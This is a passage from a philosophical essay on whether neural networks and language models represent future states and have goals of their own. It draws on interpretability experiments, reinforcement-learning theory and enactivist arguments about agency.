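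Williams gives two reasons not to conclude that the models represent colours and dates. The match could be a coincidence, since complex structures match one another in many ways. Or the model could be using a pattern in language that happens to mirror the pattern in the world. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a further reason for caution: larger models have more internal activity to search, and so more chance correlations to find. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026, much of the apparent agreement between the internal structures of different models disappeared.

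A better test is to change the network's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The first researchers to study it needed a fairly complicated probe to read the position of the pieces from its activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler probe worked if they classed each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

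This shows that the network uses the information. But the list of moves completely determines the board, so one could still describe the state as a summary of the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the state represents the board because tracking the board made the network's predictions accurate. If they are right, the state represents the present position. Othello-GPT predicts the next move, but its internal board doesn't show that it also represents any later position.

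### Networks that work out later moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for such stand-ins in the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but they switched the search off, so the network had to propose a move after processing the position once.

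"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports experiments on puzzles in which the right first move works only because of a later one. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different position in which the winning idea failed. They then copied the network's activity from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, to see which squares affected its choice of move. One of the most important was the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying the activity for that square made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. A probe could also identify that second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line of play.

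The probe alone would show only that the network contained the information. The copying experiment is better evidence that the network uses it, but doesn't quite settle what the information is about. The square is already on the board, so its importance might reflect a present weakness there rather than a future move. The sweeps in the rat hippocampus raised the same difficulty, since the platform they pointed towards already existed. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the chess results, finding that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considered alternative lines as well as the best one. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. A present weakness is a less natural explanation for these findings.

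The puzzle game Sokoban provides a clearer case. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how boxes move. They trained probes to read a route from the network's activity: for each square, whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction.

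Bush and colleagues then changed the route inside the network. In levels designed with a short path and a longer one, they added activity corresponding to the longer path, and the network often took it. The routes also improved when the network had extra processing steps before its first move, and it solved more puzzles as a result.

That last finding matters for the anticipatory account because the board doesn't change during the extra steps, so new stimuli can't explain why the route improves. The board remains in view, so this isn't complete decoupling. But the route describes moves that haven't happened, and the network revises it before acting. Bush and colleagues could also alter the route directly, and doing so changed what the network did. That makes this better evidence of a stand-in that guides action than anything from the rat studies.

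### Predicting a word and aiming at one

Predicting the next word doesn't by itself show that a language model looks ahead. During pre-training, the next word already exists but is hidden from the network, like the back of a cube, and "next" describes its place in the text. When the finished model writes, the next word does not exist yet, and the model's output helps determine what it will be. Even then, the model can give a word a high probability without having a state that represents a result and guides several steps towards it.

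A network can also contain information about later words that it did not compute in order to predict them. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish two explanations for such information. The network may compute something now only because it will be useful later, which they call pre-caching. Or whatever it computes for the present word may also be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs.

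To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained networks without rewarding them for computation that helped with later words. They found clear evidence of pre-caching in an artificial task designed to need preparation. With ordinary language, the results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased in larger models. The distinction is close to the teleosemantic question of what a state was selected for. The researchers could answer that question by changing the networks' history of selection, which nobody can do with the frog's ancestors.

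In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, which demands more preparation than most prose. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activity already included features (patterns the researchers could associate with particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit".

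When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. They repeated the experiment with 25 poems, and the model used the inserted word in its line in 70% of cases.

"Rabbit" probably began as an association with the first line, which mentioned a carrot, but association alone would not explain why the rest of the line led up to the word. The inserted words are stronger evidence of looking ahead, because nothing in the first line suggested "green", and the model had to use different wording to reach it. This resembles the flexibility that Ward requires of directive representation.

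These features meet much of the anticipatory requirement, because they stand in for a word that isn't yet on the page and guide the writing towards it. They fall short of Pezzulo's full standard if he means that a creature must produce its stand-ins unprompted, since the model formed them in response to a line someone gave it. They also don't show that the model *wants* to write "rabbit", because a word can be the endpoint that organises a sentence even if the system wouldn't try to reach it again after failing.

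Many newer models also write out their reasoning, often including a plan, before they answer or act. A written plan describes things that haven't happened, at least to its readers. Finding out whether it guides the model again requires intervention. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied greatly between tasks.

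### What general competence implies

The experiments concern particular networks, but Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a general result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment whose states it can observe and whose rules stay the same, one can recover an approximate model of that environment from the agent's choices alone.

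The proof works by offering the agent carefully designed goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. We tell the agent that it will press the button 100 times, and that it must first commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than" if k is 10 and "at most" if k is 95. If it switches at about k = 70, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

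Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a limit on how wrong the recovered probability can be:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, n measures how many steps the goals can involve, and δ is the proportion by which the agent may fall short of the best possible performance. If P is 0.5, n is 201 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.05. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the error is at most about 0.07. The guarantee therefore depends on competence over long sequences, and Richens and colleagues show that it doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results.

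Stepp and Turvey's outfielder can reach the ball without predicting where it will land. This is consistent with the theorem, because his strategy serves only one kind of goal and the theorem concerns agents that can handle a great many. But the theorem suggests that such strategies can't fully explain general competence.

The theorem shows only that an agent's choices carry information about its environment, which is less than the word "contain" may suggest. It doesn't show that any separate part of the agent holds that information, or that the agent consults it before acting. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. Only experiments like those on chess and Sokoban can show how a particular network chooses its actions.

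The recovered information is also a set of conditional facts, such as how likely the door is to open if the agent presses the button. In Grush's emulator, this is the function f, which maps a given state and command to what would follow. The anticipatory account requires something more like x', an estimate of a particular state, and that state must be one that hasn't occurred yet. An agent could have all the information in f without ever using it to produce a stand-in for the open door.

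## Whether a trained system can have goals of its own

A system can represent the future without having any goal. A weather-forecasting program may represent tomorrow's rain, but does nothing to cause or prevent it. Even when a machine does act towards an outcome, as a thermostat does in bringing a room to 20 degrees, the goal may belong only to its makers or users.

A goal is intrinsic if the standard of success belongs to the system itself. There are two main ideas about what could make this so. One is that the standard comes from the system's own history of learning, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing it has brought food. The other is that it comes from what the system needs to keep existing. Learned goals and needs often go together, but they don't have to. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it, and a stamp collector may badly want a stamp she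 doesn't need.

### Why an image classifier has no goals

Dretske, who thought that learning could give a state its content, also used learning to explain action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action on Dretske's theory:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
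2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because eating them turns out well, the bird comes to peck when its visual system is in that state. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it and acts on the thought. The learning requirement excludes thermostats. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because no individual plant learns to do this.

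Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, the network gives each category a probability for a picture, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to favour the correct label. Some pattern of activity inside the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its function is to classify pictures, but having a function isn't enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function and no goals.

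### How reinforcement learning could supply a goal

Butlin thinks systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals. Such a system acts, receives a reward (a number that may be zero or negative), and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Nobody tells it which action was correct. To collect the most reward overall, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. AlexNet can't learn this because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

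One common method, Q-learning, uses an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The number γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The system then multiplies the error by a fraction, called the learning rate, and adds the result to its old estimate.

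Suppose a system is learning a game in which it can either take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or pick up a key. The key scores nothing, but it lets the system open a chest worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the estimates for the key and the chest start at 0. The system already correctly estimates the coin at 1, but it sometimes tries the key anyway.

The first time the system picks up the key, the error is 0 and no estimate changes. Opening the chest then produces an error of 10, so the estimate for opening the chest rises by half of that, to 5. The next time the system picks up the key, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25.

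| Rounds with the key | Estimate for picking up the key | Estimate for opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After two rounds, the system gives the key a higher value than the coin, although picking up the key has never itself earned a point. It now picks up the key because of what doing so led to in earlier rounds. Butlin holds that this distinguishes having a goal from merely having a function. An action is better the more it contributes to reward over the whole round. The goal belongs to the whole system rather than to one of its parts, because the whole system interacts with the game.

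Since this account depends on how behaviour arose, two systems can behave identically although only one has goals. Suppose engineers list what the experienced player does in every situation, and train a second network to give the same answers, much as AlexNet learned to give the right labels. The copy will pick up the key too, but its training corrected it only for departing from the list, regardless of what the key led to. Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent, and accepts that a newly formed Swampman isn't one either. He also holds that a system remains an agent after its makers stop it from learning, because its past learning still explains what it does.

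This position is consistent, but it makes having a goal less useful for predicting behaviour, since treating the copy as seeking the chest would still help predict its next move. The systems' different histories matter more for explaining why each behaves as it does, and for predicting how each would behave if the rules changed and it continued training in its own way.

A history of reward also doesn't always settle what a system's goal is. If the chest were always at the right-hand end of the screen, the same rewards would favour a system that headed for the chest and one that headed right. The same problem arose with the fly and the small dark thing. Describing the goal as getting more reward covers both possibilities but leaves open what the system is after in the game.

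### Goals without a stand-in, and acting for reasons

The system doesn't have to represent the chest while it fetches the key. Its estimate for the key is a single number left over from earlier rounds. Suppose that after long practice the estimates have settled at 9 for the key and 10 for the chest, and someone then empties the chest permanently. By the same rule, the system will fetch the key six more times before the key's estimate falls below 1 and the system goes back to the coin.

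Other systems learn a model of what each action leads to. Butlin describes one such algorithm, R-Max, which fills in one table with the situation to expect after each action and another with the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it compares the possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps and begins the one with the highest expected reward. Once its table showed that the chest was empty, it would take the coin in the next round.

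In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial systems that use a model to search forward can perform what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". This seems right, because such a system picks up the key because of what it currently predicts the key will lead to. The system also comes close to meeting Pezzulo's requirement for a mind, since the predicted chest stands in for something that hasn't happened yet and guides the choice.

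But if Butlin is right about goals, looking ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient for having them. The Q-learning system has a goal without looking ahead. A traditional chess program looks many moves ahead, but it isn't an agent on his account because it hasn't learned anything. Its programmers supplied both the rules and the method of scoring positions.

### Whether language models have learned goals

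Butlin denies that pre-training alone can make a language model an agent. In pre-training, the model's prediction of the next word doesn't change how the text continues. The model is therefore in much the same position as the copy of the game player. People wrote the texts for many purposes, but training corrects the model only for failing to match their words.

Reinforcement learning may change this. According to Butlin, a system can produce one word for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. Training on people's rankings of answers seems to meet both requirements if each word counts as a separate output. Each word becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer.

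If the whole answer counts as a single output, however, the model answers one prompt and then receives another, unrelated one. This is more like choosing between slot machines whose odds never change. Butlin says systems that solve such problems aren't generally agents, because choosing a machine doesn't change the situation the system faces next.

The programming problems that developers use in training can also take many steps. A model might run a program, read the error message, edit the code and try again several times before it receives any reward. How one counts outputs then matters less, because the computer responds between steps. A model that learns to check its code early because this leads to better results later has goals by Butlin's criterion, since it has learned the same kind of thing that the game player learned about the key.

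In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have desires. One view they consider is interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Language models that write software are good candidates because they can break a large task into smaller ones, make a plan, test the results and try again when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The goal comes from the user's prompt, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. A model's tendencies also come from a mixture of pre-training, later training and instructions, which may not produce a coherent set of desires.

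Not all chatbots lack memory any more, since some now keep a record of earlier conversations. A goal that a system gets from a prompt can still be its own, because an employee can adopt a goal when her manager asks her to. Teleosemanticists could treat such goals as Millikan treats the chameleon's colour. If training has given a model the function of taking on whatever goal its prompt describes, then a new prompt gives it a new goal, just as a new branch gives the chameleon's skin a new colour to match.

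Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim. They suggest that perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or perhaps a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. They leave the question open. The second reply would need independent evidence, because almost anything a chatbot does could be interpreted as an attempt to please someone.

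Researchers can at least measure stability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests in which a language model had to navigate a grid to reach a goal. Its performance depended on the grid's difficulty but held up under changes that left the difficulty the same. This counts against the worry about instability, though only in a very simple setting.

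### Whether language models have intentions

Iwan Williams asks about intentions, which differ from desires because they settle what to do. Someone can want both to eat cake and to lose weight, but if she intends to eat the cake, she has decided to do so. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he describes five marks of human intentions: they direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can leave details open, commit a person to one course of action, and shape further plans.

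Williams looks for these marks in two kinds of internal state. Eric Todd and colleagues found the first, which they call function vectors, by studying how models pick up a task from a few examples. When a model is given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a pattern of activity helps it give the opposite of the next word it is shown. If researchers add this pattern while the model processes the word "common" by itself, the model answers "rare". Williams's other example is the feature for "rabbit" that became active before Claude wrote its rhyming line.

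Both kinds of state influence what the model writes, but Williams finds little sign of commitment. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, each making a different ending more likely. The model outputs probabilities, and a partly random draw then determines which word appears, so the model can make an ending more likely without choosing it. Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways but not others, and that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether they are intentions.

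A model that writes out a plan before starting work might be better at committing to it, because the plan stays in the model's input and can rule out alternatives at later steps. If so, the commitment would depend on the written text as well as on the model's internal states.

Williams also explains why training may affect whether these states direct behaviour in the full sense. The model doesn't generate text in pre-training, so the training may have favoured the "rabbit" feature because it helped to predict text, and its power to steer writing may be a side effect. If functions depend on history, which Williams doubts, the feature could acquire the function of steering writing only from training in which the model generates text. That would fit Butlin's view that pre-training alone doesn't produce goals.

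### The objection that nothing is at stake

Enactivists would deny that training of any kind is enough, because the game player will continue to exist whether or not it ever opens the chest. Sims makes a similar point with an imaginary robot cell that learns which conditions follow which and prepares for them. Its makers have also programmed it to swim away from water that is too hot or too cold for its moving parts. The robot could keep its temperature right while "starving to death", because it never looks for a source of energy. Sims concludes that the right temperature isn't a goal for the robot as a whole. In a bacterium, by contrast, metabolism produces every part. If the flagella stop working, the cell can't reach food, and eventually all its other parts fail too.

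The example may show only that the robot's makers left something out. They could add a battery gauge and a program for finding a charger, as the makers of some robot vacuum cleaners do. But the point about parts depending on one another is harder to answer. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery will work as before once someone charges it, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough falls apart. Sims suspects that a robot would need something like a metabolism to have goals in his sense.

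Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, draw a similar contrast from Jonas. A machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism must stay active to exist. They call these ways of existing "being by being" and "being by doing", and argue that a system has something to be concerned about only if it exists by doing. One of Jonas's examples was a torpedo that can use its sensors and steering to reach a ship but doesn't benefit from hitting it.

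Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends the argument to algorithms in general. He holds that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas someone else provides an algorithm's environment and target. He also points out that computers, unlike organisms, keep software separate from hardware. This separation makes it harder to say what could be at stake for a language model, because engineers can run an exact copy on another computer if one breaks down.

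Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, judge language models by three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual sustained by its own activity, be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, and generate its own norms. They compare a language model to a library that talks, and argue that it isn't an individual in this sense because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. They also argue that it doesn't generate its own norms and is at best partly the source of its interactions.

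In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, so its activity doesn't directly affect it. During reinforcement learning, however, each answer can lead to a change in the weights. An enactivist can reply that being changed isn't the same as being at risk. Training preserves whichever weights score well, but the model normally does nothing to preserve the weights it has, whereas a bacterium keeps itself alive through its own activity.

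### Machines with needs

Some researchers have tried to give machines needs. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot described by Parisi, with two inputs meant to stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke regard talk of its desire to drink as a metaphor. In their view, the "thirst" input means thirst only to an observer, and adding such inputs just complicates the link between the robot's sensors and motors.

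Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tie the reward itself to the condition of the body. In their theory, an animal has a set point for each internal quantity, such as temperature, and its drive measures how far it is from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

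reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple case, the drive is the distance from an energy level of 100. A snack that supplies 20 units takes a creature from 60 to 80, so its drive falls from 40 to 20 and the reward is 20. If the creature is at 95, the same snack takes it to 115. Its drive rises from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10. Designers no longer have to decide how much a snack is worth, because its worth depends on the creature's condition.

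Keramati and Gutkin also proved that if later rewards count for less, maximizing reward amounts to staying as close as possible to the set points over time. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues (2024) trained simulated agents on rewards based on drive. The agents learned to behave differently depending on their internal condition.

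These agents do more than Parisi's robot, because their internal condition determines what counts as success in learning. But their energy level is only a number in a program. When it reaches zero, nothing happens to the agent unless the programmers have added a rule, and the usual rule ends that run of the simulation.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) propose giving robots soft, vulnerable bodies with sensors that register damage. Such a robot would regulate the actual condition of its body, and serious damage would make it worse at doing so. This comes much closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity, because the robot would have a real limit to avoid.

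The robot still wouldn't make its own parts, so it wouldn't meet Jaeger's criterion. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way of existing by doing. If a robot had to keep repairing itself to avoid falling apart, and could detect when its repairs weren't keeping up, it would be hard to say that it had nothing at stake.

### Whether it matters who chose the goal

A common argument holds that machines don't have goals of their own because their designers choose the reward. If this means that a goal must originate with whatever has it, then rats don't have goals of their own either, because they don't choose their rewards. They like sugar because sweet foods nourished their ancestors, and natural selection favored a taste for them.

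Designers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. The maker of a thermostat wants to keep rooms warm, so the thermostat can get its purpose from its maker. But a system can have goals of its own even if someone made it for a purpose. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, for example, but a sheepdog's eagerness to herd is still its own. Butlin notes that the capacity to learn always comes from either natural selection or design, and he takes both origins to support the idea that learning can give a system standards of success.

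Enactivists can give up the argument about designers and keep their conclusion. In their view, sugar is good for a rat because of how the rat's body works now, whatever natural selection did. They can say that points do the game player no good, whoever chose them. That is a good reason to deny that the game player has needs, but it is a reason to deny that it has goals only if every goal must serve a need.

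### Goals unrelated to survival

People have many goals that don't serve their needs, such as the plans Sims mentions for events after their deaths. A hunger striker even pursues her goal by refusing the food she needs. Self-maintenance explains her hunger, but we can't explain her strike without mentioning what she has learned about her government.

An enactivist can reply that only a living thing could come to care about anything, so even a hunger strike depends on a kind of concern that began with metabolism. Caring may have arisen this way in animals, but it doesn't follow that goals can arise only this way. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that their claim about metabolism doesn't follow by logical necessity, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

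Barandiaran and Rama's theory of habits gives enactivists a better explanation of goals that don't serve survival, but it also loosens the connection between goals and life. The idea of a habit that grows stronger with repetition doesn't require a metabolism. An artificial system that kept learning as it acted might develop many interdependent habits, and so have the kind of norms the theory describes. A language model with fixed weights wouldn't qualify, because using it doesn't strengthen any of its tendencies. To exclude the system that keeps learning, enactivists would have to explain why habits can generate norms only in a living body.

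Those who base goals on learning have a different problem, because a learned goal sets a standard for a program's actions without making failure bad for the program. If Butlin is right, even the small program that learns to fetch the key has a goal, but few people would think it matters to the program whether it succeeds.
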